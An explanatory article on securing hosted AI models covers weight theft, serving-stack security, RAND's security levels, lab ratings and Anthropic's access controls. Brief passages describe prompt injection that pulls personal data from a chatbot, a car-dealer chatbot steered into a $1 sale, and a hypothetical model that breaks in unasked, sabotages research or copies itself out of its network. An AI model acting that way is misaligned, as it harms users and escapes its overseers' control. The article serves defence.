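# Infrastructure security of hosted AI models: protecting the weights and protecting the service

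## What a hosted AI model consists of and who protects each part

A hosted AI model runs on a company's servers, and users reach it over a network. When someone uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, their phone or laptop sends a question and gets an answer back, but never holds the model. *Inference* means running a trained model to produce an answer.

The owner of a hosted AI model has two security tasks. The first is to stop anyone from copying the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine what it can do. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, estimates that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. These are stored as files, as OpenAI pointed out in a 2024 statement reported by The Decoder, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can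 run the model. The second task is to keep the serving stack private, unaltered and running. The serving stack is everything between a user's request and the answer: the gateway, the safeguards, the inference software, the servers and the logs.

### The path of a request

When someone types a question into a chat application, the application encrypts it before sending it to the service, so that nobody listening on the network can read it. In most services, the encryption ends at the entry point to the provider's systems, and the question travels through them in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic contrast this with end-to-end encryption, in which only a protected area of the inference server can decrypt the text.

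A gateway behind the service's public entry point checks which account sent each request, whether that account may use the model, and whether it has exceeded its rate limit. These limits can be high. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to models from several developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. A Bedrock customer may by default send Claude 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*.

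The request then goes through a safeguard classifier, a separate model that looks for dangerous content and can block it. If the request passes, a scheduler picks a server with free capacity and groups the request with others. It does this because GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, are most efficient when they work on many requests at once.

The GPU server already holds the weights in memory. It combines the question with the weights in a long series of multiplications to produce one token of the answer, then repeats the process for each following token until the answer is complete. A large model does not fit on one chip, so several chips, sometimes in several machines, each hold part of it and exchange intermediate results.

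The service runs a second check on the answer, and some services do this while the model is still producing it. The service sends the answer back over the encrypted connection and logs the account, the time and the number of tokens. Some services also store the text of the exchange for a while and search it for misuse later.

### Who runs each step

The company that trained the model may have nothing to do with most of these steps. Three arrangements are common:

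| Step | Developer serves its own model | Cloud sells access to the model | Customer runs an open-weight model on rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection, gateway, rate limits | Developer | Cloud | Customer |
| Checks on requests and answers | Developer | Cloud, partly on the developer's terms | Customer, if anyone |
| Scheduler and inference software | Developer | Cloud, with software from the developer | Customer |
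| Hardware and building | Developer, or a cloud it rents from | Cloud | Cloud |
| Logs | Developer | Cloud | Customer |

When a developer rents its machines, it shares responsibility for security with the cloud company. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* describes a typical division. AWS secures the buildings, the hardware, the network and the host system, which includes the virtualisation layer that divides one physical machine among several customers. The developer secures the operating system of its own virtual machine, everything else it installs, and the firewall settings.

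The company that bills the customer may not be the one that operates the stack. AWS customers can buy Claude in two ways. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a product that customers sign in to and pay for through AWS, while Anthropic operates the stack and processes the prompts. With Bedrock, AWS operates the stack and processes the prompts. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps one account per model developer in each region, copies the developer's software into it after delivery, and gives the developer no access to the account. Anthropic's staff therefore cannot see Bedrock's logs or its customers' prompts.

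On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, either Microsoft or the model's developer may operate the inference. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes an option in which Claude runs on Azure and Anthropic operates the inference. In that option, Azure's infrastructure handles the incoming requests and the GPU work, Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported. Microsoft itself operates the inference for OpenAI's models on Azure. Gregor Beuster, an engineer whom InfoQ (2026) quoted on the reaction of German companies, said those models were much easier to get approved.

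A developer can also set terms for a step it does not run. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers who wanted it had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS instead keeps the text in its own systems for up to 30 days, may have its staff review it, and does not pass it to Anthropic. Anthropic still requires the review as a condition for access, though some customers can qualify for an exemption. For OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, AWS retains only the traffic its classifiers have flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

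In the third arrangement, the customer does nearly all the work. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but a company that runs one on rented machines has to build the request path itself. Much of the software is designed on that assumption. vLLM, an open-source inference program, can require a key, but only for some of its functions, so vLLM's *Security* advises operators to put another server in front of it for sign-in checks, rate limits and logging. The customer doesn't get the classifiers either. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it warned that some users would need extra safeguards to match the protections around the models it serves itself.

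With so many parties involved, each can blame another when something fails. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives an example in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). An attacker sends a company's chatbot text that overrides its instructions, which is called prompt injection, and gets personal data out of a connected database. CoSAI holds the model's developer accountable for the model's weakness to such text, the cloud provider for containing the damage, the application's builder for letting the chatbot reach the data, and the company that deployed it for not classifying the data properly. CoSAI's rule is that every component should have exactly one accountable party. But its own table marks many layers as shared between customer and provider, so the rule can only work once someone has divided those layers into smaller jobs.

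### What ordinary security covers

Most of the measures that protect a hosted model would also protect a bank's website. Operators guard against outside intruders by closing unneeded network ports, installing updates promptly and keeping internal machines on a separate network. The separate network matters a great deal for large models because when vLLM spreads a model over several machines, the traffic between them is "insecure by default", according to its developers, and anyone who gets onto that network can interfere with the traffic.

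Cloud companies also have to protect their customers from one another, which is called tenant isolation. Two rivals may have virtual machines on the same physical server, and the virtualisation layer must keep each from reading the other's memory.

Dishonest staff are a harder problem, because they start with legitimate access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that blocking employees from logging in to a machine is not enough. An employee can also use the cloud company's control plane, a set of administrative tools, to copy a server or change its security settings without logging in. AWS designed its Nitro system to lock out its own operators entirely, and had a third party check the design. Outsiders find such promises difficult to verify themselves.

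An attacker with a stolen password or key looks like the rightful user, so operators ask for a second proof of identity, give each account as few rights as possible, and make credentials expire. The temporary credentials that Anthropic describes for Claude on Bedrock last at most 12 hours.

Altered software can come in through the operator's own tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk on a vendor's tools for building protected programs. The tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have inserted malicious code into them. The standard defence is to sign software digitally and check the signature before running it.

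Outages can happen without an attack, but attackers can also cause them. To reduce the risk, operators keep spare capacity and limit the resources a single request can use. vLLM has such limits because a message of a few hundred bytes could otherwise expand to hundreds of gigabytes in the server's memory.

### Six outcomes, three kinds of work

None of these measures makes the model behave well. The table sorts six bad outcomes by the kind of work that addresses them. "Weight protection" means measures specifically against copying the weights, such as a cap on how fast data can leave the network.

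| Outcome | Weight protection | Serving security | Work on the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights copied | Yes | Partly | No |
| Weights or serving code altered | Partly | Yes | No |
| Users' data read | No | Yes | Partly |
| Computing power or keys stolen | No | Yes | Partly |
| Service stopped | No | Yes | No |
| Harm done by the model with nothing breached | No | Partly | Yes |

Some of the "partly" marks need explaining. Access controls on the weight files usually prevent people from replacing the weights as well as reading them, but a cap on outgoing data doesn't stop an attacker from putting in altered weights. Users' data and keys can leak through a break-in, which serving security covers, or through a chatbot that an attacker has manipulated into revealing them, as in CoSAI's example. A model that resists such manipulation makes the second kind of leak harder to cause.

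The last row covers harm that occurs even though everything works as built. CoSAI gives two small examples. An airline's chatbot misstated the company's bereavement policy, and a Canadian ruling made the airline pay the customer $812.02. A car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 after a customer steered it into the deal. A firewall would not have prevented either one. Serving security still gets a "partly" because the classifiers and logs that could catch a harmful answer run in the serving stack and help only if nobody disables them.

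The table assumes the attacker is a person, or a program doing what a person wants. If an AI model breaks into a system without being asked to, the model's behaviour is relevant to the first five rows too.

### One secret and one changing system

The two security tasks differ mostly in what happens after a failure. The American research institute RAND (2024) studied only the theft of weights, not tampering, outages or misuse of the public interface, mainly because the weights condense everything that went into a model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

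A stolen copy also runs without the request path's gateway, classifiers and logs unless the thief adds them, and the owner cannot recall it. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly. OpenAI described the same loss of control over weights released on purpose, saying that after it released gpt-oss it could neither add protections nor revoke anyone's access.

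Some features of model weights make them easier to protect from theft. A finished model's weights seldom change, and few people need to read them in full. RAND argues that most work can go through narrow interfaces that let programs use the weights without letting anyone copy them. The files are also very large (terabytes for a leading model), so unauthorised copying is easier to notice than the theft of a password.

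The serving stack is harder to defend because engineers change it all the time and it must accept requests from strangers to earn money. It will have flaws, but its owner can usually repair it by canceling the stolen key, fixing the program, reloading clean weights, or restarting the service. Repair can't undo the exposure of private conversations an intruder has already read, but that loss is limited to what passed through the system during the intrusion. A stolen model, by contrast, keeps working for as long as the thief has hardware to run it.

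### Where the two tasks overlap

This division does not hold at the GPU server. Inference is arithmetic on the weights, so the server needs the weights, the user's question and the answer in readable form. Methods exist for computing on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed that AI services require. A company should encrypt the weight files on disk, but it has to decrypt them before the model can answer any questions. An intruder who gains enough control of the server may be able to read the decrypted weights from its memory.

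Breaking into the service does not always expose the weights. A foothold in the gateway, or an account with few permissions, does not give access to the GPU's memory, and an attacker who does reach that memory still has to copy terabytes out unnoticed. Some newer chips also have hardware protection meant to hide the memory even from the machine's own operator. RAND's scale of five security levels is meant to measure how strong an attacker these defenses can withstand.

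An attacker can get the weights by a simpler route than reading them from memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a developer that keeps its encrypted weights in AWS's storage and the key in AWS's key service. An attacker who takes over the developer's AWS administrator account can find the files, change one policy to give himself permission to decrypt them, and steal the model. He can do this without breaking the encryption or attacking a GPU, because the failure is in protecting a login, one of the most ordinary jobs in server security.

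The overlap also determines who has to be trusted. When AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, the weights are in use on machines that Anthropic's staff cannot enter, so Anthropic depends on AWS to keep intruders out. A customer running an open-weight model doesn't need to protect the weights unless it has trained the model further on private data, because the weights are public and RAND sees no value in guarding one copy of them. The customer still has to protect the prompts, keys and expensive computing power on its server, without the developer's help.

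## RAND's five security levels and how the leading labs rate on them

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each should withstand. RAND's researchers listed the ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and worked out what a company would need to stop them. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from companies that build the most capable models and six national security officials.

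### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

The list has 38 "attack vectors" in nine groups. Each vector either gets an attacker to the weights or brings him a step closer.

| Group | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a known flaw that the company has not patched |
| Stealing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor in a login or encryption product |
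| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training another model on the first one's answers (distillation) |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that a chip gives off as it works |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software that the company uses |
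| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

RAND found real cases of nearly all of these attacks, including some that sound far-fetched. Thieves posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders at a London branch of a Japanese bank. Others got into the retailer Target's network through its heating and air-conditioning system. Some of the tools are also cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

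RAND also divided attackers into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, based on their money, skill and existing access. OC1 is an amateur. OC2 is a professional who makes a moderate effort or has no particular target. OC3 includes major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the ordinary operations of leading state hacking groups, and the most capable countries can run more than 100 of these operations a year. OC5 covers the few operations that those countries make their top priority.

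The experts then estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each vector against an ordinary technology company with basic security. They used a scale from 1 (at most a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). RAND's press release gives the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, where an amateur has less than a 20% chance of success and the most capable state has more than 80%.

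These scores are rough estimates of the centre of expert opinion, not calculated averages. An attack counts as a success if it gets the thief one useful step closer to the weights. The experts mostly agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed about states. RAND thinks its scores for states may be too low, because most of the advanced attacks that national security experts know about have never become public.

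### What each level adds

RAND used the scores to assign each defence to the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of carrying out the attack it protects against. Each level also includes all the defences from the levels below it. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are beyond the reach of the first three classes of attacker but within reach of states, so a company can ignore them until it aims for SL4.

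| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encrypted weights, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, tests by outside experts |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | A few central copies, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
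| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, a hardware egress limit, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation or purpose-built sealed hardware, eight independent layers |

An egress limit is a cap on how fast data can leave a network. A layer of defence is independent if it should still hold after every other layer has failed. Testers try each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test. RAND asks for more layers at the higher levels because strong attackers have zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. A company can't patch these flaws in advance, so it needs another layer behind any that they defeat.

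A company can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another. If it guards its main servers perfectly but a researcher leaves a copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine, a thief can still steal that copy.

RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the relevant attackers, but it says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024 it thought no company could reach SL5 yet. It also saw no way to use off-the-shelf products to defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a serious problem for hosted models, which users must reach over a network. RAND suggested keeping the weights inside sealed devices that can run a model but cannot output its weights, though it knew of no one who had built such a device.

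The experts agreed on most of SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND therefore offers the levels as a guide for security teams, not a pass-or-fail standard for companies.

### Bribed and threatened staff, from SL2 to SL5

Higher security levels demand much more protection against disloyal or frightened employees. RAND estimates that attackers in the two weakest classes have at most a 20% chance of getting what they need through bribery or extortion. The chance is 60% to 80% for OC3 and OC4, and higher for OC5.

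RAND argues that employees' loyalty is a weaker defence than it seems, because a recruiter can lie about who he is and what he wants. He might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that helping him will slow it down. He might also ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report the employee for it.

At SL2, a company does little to protect against insiders. RAND leaves them out of the threats that SL2 should withstand, even though it considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. The company trains its staff, sends them fake phishing emails to find out who needs more training, and records who uses the weights. Everyone on the relevant development team may still have access to the weights.

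SL3 limits what any one employee can do. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, with a cap on the output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy, and two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The company checks the background of every employee and repeats an extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also trains staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of the cases, other people had noticed something wrong before the arrest.

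At SL4, a company has to plan for several employees colluding, or for an attacker who controls several employees' computers. Even two people together cannot get to the machines that hold the weights without further approval. A change to the code that controls access to the weights has to wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker can't propose and approve it while everyone else is asleep. People with direct access go through a reliability programme like the US military's for staff who work with nuclear weapons. The company also vets its investors, who could otherwise put pressure on it.

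At SL5, nobody works on the system alone, even with full authorisation. Senior officials and staff who handle sensitive material get security guards and counterintelligence support, which makes them harder to threaten.

This protection comes only at SL5, although RAND thinks an OC3 attacker would already have a good chance of success with extortion. Most of the SL3 measures instead make sure that no employee can hand over the weights alone, which is easier than guarding hundreds of employees at home. RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should have access. Some said weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

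### OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter. In a story carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters said it could not verify the report and got no immediate reply from either company. The Israeli news site ynet noted that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

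Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to The Free Press Journal (2026), Rosen called that level well below what a company needs against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

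ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) includes responses from Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which claimed a higher security level. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. According to ynet, an Anthropic spokesperson also said that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers.

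The exact rating depends on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's own admission is better evidence that it could not reliably stop a capable state, because a company has little reason to invent such a weakness. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, The Free Press Journal reported. It added that no leading AI developer had reached the level required.

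The admission about insiders may also help explain how a company can be just below SL3. That level covers both outside criminals and the company's own employees, and the defences against them only partly overlap. A company could be good at keeping criminal gangs out and still miss SL3 because too many of its staff could copy the weights. A company below SL3 may be vulnerable to one angry employee as well as to China, the focus of most of the press coverage.

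Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, gave a similar estimate earlier, in a May 2025 talk. Thiergart said most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and thought the most advanced might have started on some SL4 measures while others were much further behind. This was an informal judgement based on dealing with the companies, so it can't show exactly how far they moved in the following 19 months. But if both assessments are about right, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has moved up a full level since then.

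OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024, before Thiergart's talk, and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, according to a 2025 Financial Times report summarised by the Ukrainian news site Babel. By the time of that report, OpenAI kept much of its technology on computers cut off from the internet and other networks, and some rooms opened only with a fingerprint. To protect the weights, it blocked all internet connections it had not specifically approved. While it was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, employees had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in a shared office. Several of these measures resemble ones that RAND puts at SL3 or higher, but they do not by themselves put a company at that level, because an attacker will look for any protections it lacks.

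Rosen said the next steps would be to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more strictly and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. All of these could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wanted the US government to be more involved, because it has classified assessments of foreign hackers that the companies lack.

### A draft standard for SL5

RAND described SL5 but left much of the engineering to others. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, took up that work in March 2025. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force wants US labs to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The institute thinks that on the current path, AI will probably be automating AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

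*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, is dated March 2026 and was published in May. It sets a target of 2028 or 2029. Security staff from AI labs, government specialists and data centre operators contributed, and the acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. The standard is designed for an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with skills years ahead of anything public and up to $1 billion to spend.

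The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many organisations with high security needs already use it. Many of the controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in, and the draft completes some of these and adds guidance. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation choose which. Thiergart and colleagues tell organisations to focus on actions involving the protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. A company that already follows NIST's catalogue can see what it would have to change.

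The draft covers only part of what SL5 requires. It starts with measures that take years to prepare, which mostly concern buildings, hardware and staff:

- **Buildings.** Anyone using the protected network must be in a room built to part of the US intelligence community's standard for handling secrets. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier with shielding against radio signals. Windows are prohibited unless safety codes require them, and so are wireless devices. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be inside at all times.
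- **Hardware.** The AI chips must keep their memory hidden from the computer they are installed in, encrypt the data they send each other, and resist physical tampering. Chip companies have to include these features before they send a design to the factory, so an AI company has to ask for them years in advance.
- **Staff.** Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances, and at the top two levels the company interviews both them and their references. It screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

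Thirteen months is more than twice the interval RAND recommended for SL3. The draft partly makes up for this with intensive monitoring of the most sensitive staff, which can trigger a new screening at any time. But private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private system would be good enough for SL5. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart raised two problems with government clearances: they were too slow for the AI industry, and many of its technical staff were not US citizens.

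The strictest rules apply to what Thiergart and colleagues call weight enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that works on them directly. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and digitally signed, so nobody can write programs inside it. Each enclave occupies a single site and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Transfers too large for that limit must travel on encrypted storage devices, which may make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

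The protected network has no outside connections, so the public cannot access anything on it. The draft is mainly for labs that use their models for internal AI research, where the models may be worth more than they would earn from customers. It does not explain how to offer an SL5 model to the public. In 2025, Thiergart had listed as an open problem whether a company could continue to run inference at SL5 or would have to close everything off. For now, a lab that wanted SL5 protection for its best model would probably have to keep that model for internal use and offer customers a different one.

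### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. "Unreleased" most naturally means "not published", so the duty should extend to a closed model that millions of people use through an app. But the law does not set a minimum level of security, so a developer at SL2 could comply by describing its SL2 practices accurately and keeping to them.

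The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Companies that sign it must state which attackers they intend to withstand, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. This minimum roughly matches SL3. Whether a company should also plan for a foreign intelligence service depends on which other attackers it expects. For unreleased weights, the code's measures include encryption, a register of where the weights are stored, and background checks on anyone who could access them.

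### What the levels do not measure

A high security level means that the weights are hard to steal, but not necessarily that users' conversations are safe. Some measures, such as installing software updates promptly and strictly controlling passwords, help protect both, but many of the most demanding ones apply only to the systems that hold the weights. A company could keep its weights on an isolated system and its chat logs in a poorly protected database.

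The levels do not measure uptime either, and SL5 could reduce it. RAND wants a company at that level to keep its security rules in force even when the system is down. For example, staff would not be allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in the service.

RAND mentions safeguards against misuse only in passing. At SL3, it asks companies to detect and block requests for dangerous content and attempts to get around the model's restrictions. It also asks them to compare their security software regularly with a clean reference copy, and notes that the same check could reveal tampering elsewhere in the system. But it does not say how many dangerous requests the safeguards should catch, and it considers defences specific to AI less reliable than most of the other defences it lists.

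Thiergart and colleagues go further than RAND by aiming to keep the protected models unaltered and available as well as secret. They require companies to screen outside data for material that could corrupt a model. They also count a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out of the network as an insider threat. Many of the defences against spies would also hinder such a model, but Thiergart and colleagues have left measures aimed specifically at it for a later version.

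## How Anthropic restricts access to its model weights

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten security controls that protect Claude's weights from theft. The controls apply to models under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), the stronger of Anthropic's two tiers of protection. In February these models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic sells access to all three directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it has to protect copies of the weights in more than one company's data centres.

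### From an employee's laptop to the weights

Anthropic allows only pre-approved software to run on employee devices, a control called binary allowlisting. If a criminal group trying to copy Opus 4.6 emailed an employee a malicious program disguised as a document, the program would not start. The group could still exploit a flaw in an approved program or slip malicious code into an update. Programmers' devices are harder to protect because programmers need tools that run newly written code, and such a tool may run an attacker's code just as readily. Anthropic's October 2024 plans also included scanning incoming software packages and restricting access for devices that lacked critical updates, which would close some of these gaps.

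The group might instead try to steal a password with a copy of Anthropic's login page. But employees sign in with a hardware security key, a physical device that works only with the genuine web address, so the group couldn't reuse anything entered on the fake page. It also couldn't sign in from its own computer, because systems that contain weights accept only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved. Both checks happen at sign-in, so an intruder who already controls an approved laptop can wait for its owner to sign in and then use the open session.

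Anthropic requires users of cloud accounts with special permissions to sign in again every hour. A thief who has copied a login session to another machine has at most an hour to use it. The limit is less of an obstacle to an intruder who stays on the user's laptop, because he can use the new session each time the user signs in again.

An employee who wants access to Anthropic's model weights has to request it, and a second employee has to approve the request. This rule can stop a thief with one stolen account, or an employee acting alone. It fails if the second person approves requests out of habit, or if the thief controls both accounts. Under Anthropic's 2024 plans, employees would also have to justify each request, and they would get only temporary access with the fewest permissions the job needed.

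Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, so a thief with stolen credentials would have to send requests through a computer in an approved location. It separates its more sensitive systems from the less sensitive ones, so an intruder in an office system can't move straight to the machines that hold the weights. But some connections have to cross those boundaries, for example to install new software, and each one is a possible way in.

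If the group reaches the weights, its easiest next step would be to copy them to its own cloud storage account. Anthropic uses the cloud companies' policy settings to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. An attacker with a hijacked administrator account might switch those settings off.

An attacker could try to send the weights out over the network. Anthropic's egress limits cap the speed of such transfers, so copying several terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice. An attacker may still try to copy the weights slowly enough to stay under the cap, and the cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of a data centre.

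The tenth control is central monitoring. Anthropic collects logs from across its systems and uses software to search them for unusual patterns. The software has to distinguish theft from employees' legitimate use of the weights, and someone has to respond before a thief finishes copying them. In 2024, Anthropic also planned to add fake weight files to its systems. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open these files, so an alert that someone has opened one is much less likely to be a false alarm.

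Some of these ten controls can fail together, so they are not ten independent layers of defence in RAND's sense. An intruder using an approved laptop in an approved location, with the owner signed in, gets past the hardware key, the device check, the hourly sign-in and the location check. The other controls may still stop the intruder.

Several of the controls also apply only to people. An inference server has to load the weights to run the model, presumably without an employee getting a colleague's approval each time. An attacker who breaks into that server through a software flaw bypasses the controls on laptops, sign-in and second-person approval, but still faces the separated networks, storage restrictions, egress limits and monitoring.

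### Whom the programme is not meant to stop

Anthropic designed the programme to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It puts three groups out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new combinations of attacks or by compromising an employee
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, which can build new attacks from zero-days
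- sophisticated insiders

Anthropic classes insiders as "sophisticated" by their access, not their skill. The term covers any insider who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Even an unskilled engineer with the right permissions therefore counts. The second approver would still make theft harder for that engineer, but Anthropic does not claim that its controls would be enough to stop sophisticated insiders, the employees who would find theft easiest.

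Until May 2025, this exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic extended it to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, and called the change a minor revision. That same month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic released its first models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons, another part of ASL-3. Anthropic therefore reduced the protection its security standard required at about the time it first had to meet that standard.

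It is also unclear whether "insiders" includes staff at the cloud companies. Some of these staff may be able to reach the systems that process Claude's weights, or change the rules that block their access. If Anthropic counts them as insiders, it has excluded people it neither hires nor supervises, some of whom work for companies that build competing models. If it counts them as outsiders, its checks on laptops and sign-ins may do little to stop them, because they have their own access. Anthropic then depends on the cloud companies' protections, such as the AWS system that locks out Amazon's own operators.

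Anthropic recommends much stronger security for the industry than it promises to provide itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends roughly RAND's SL4 for models that could significantly help expert teams make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends the same level plus protection against malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to these measures unilaterally, because if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

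That argument is strongest for measures that would slow a company down a great deal, as SL4 probably would. A thief whom Anthropic keeps out might steal a similar model from a less careful competitor instead, so the world would gain less from Anthropic's effort than Anthropic would lose by slowing down. But this depends on a competitor having a similar model. When Anthropic has the most capable model, no other company can leak an equivalent one, so better protection at Anthropic is valuable whatever the others do.

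### Why theft is becoming harder to prevent

Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. Its appendix on weight security lists the same ten controls and gives three reasons why protecting the weights is getting harder, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is.

Anthropic is adding computing power from several providers, some with better security than others. A thief can target the weakest, so a new provider with poor security can undermine good security elsewhere. Anthropic is also taking on more of the security work itself. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, because it was building its own data centres and making more use of "bare-metal" machines, which customers use without the cloud's virtualisation layer. In its own data centres, Anthropic can't rely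 on a cloud company to secure the building and the host system.

Anthropic also expects AI models to become more capable faster than companies can strengthen their security, and motivated attackers to use methods that companies can't reliably stop. This is a problem for a programme whose scope depends on the attacker's skill. If AI lets an ordinary criminal gang find zero-days and combine them into a new attack, the gang will be able to do what Anthropic now expects only from states and about ten other groups.

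The third reason is that Anthropic's other protections increase the incentive to steal the weights by making the alternatives more difficult. Someone who wants to use Claude without safeguards can try to open an account under a false identity, or can train another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic is making both harder by checking customers more strictly and disguising some of the text that would be useful for training. It is also limiting customers' option to have none of their data retained, which makes misuse easier to detect.

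How much protecting the weights matters depends on what else an attacker could get. If an open-weight model is nearly as good, a thief can download it and remove its safeguards without breaking in anywhere. According to ai.rud.is, this is already possible, and the open-weight GLM 5.3 is as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5. If that is right, someone who only wants a powerful model without safeguards has little reason to steal Claude. A competitor or a state might still want the weights to learn how Anthropic built Claude.

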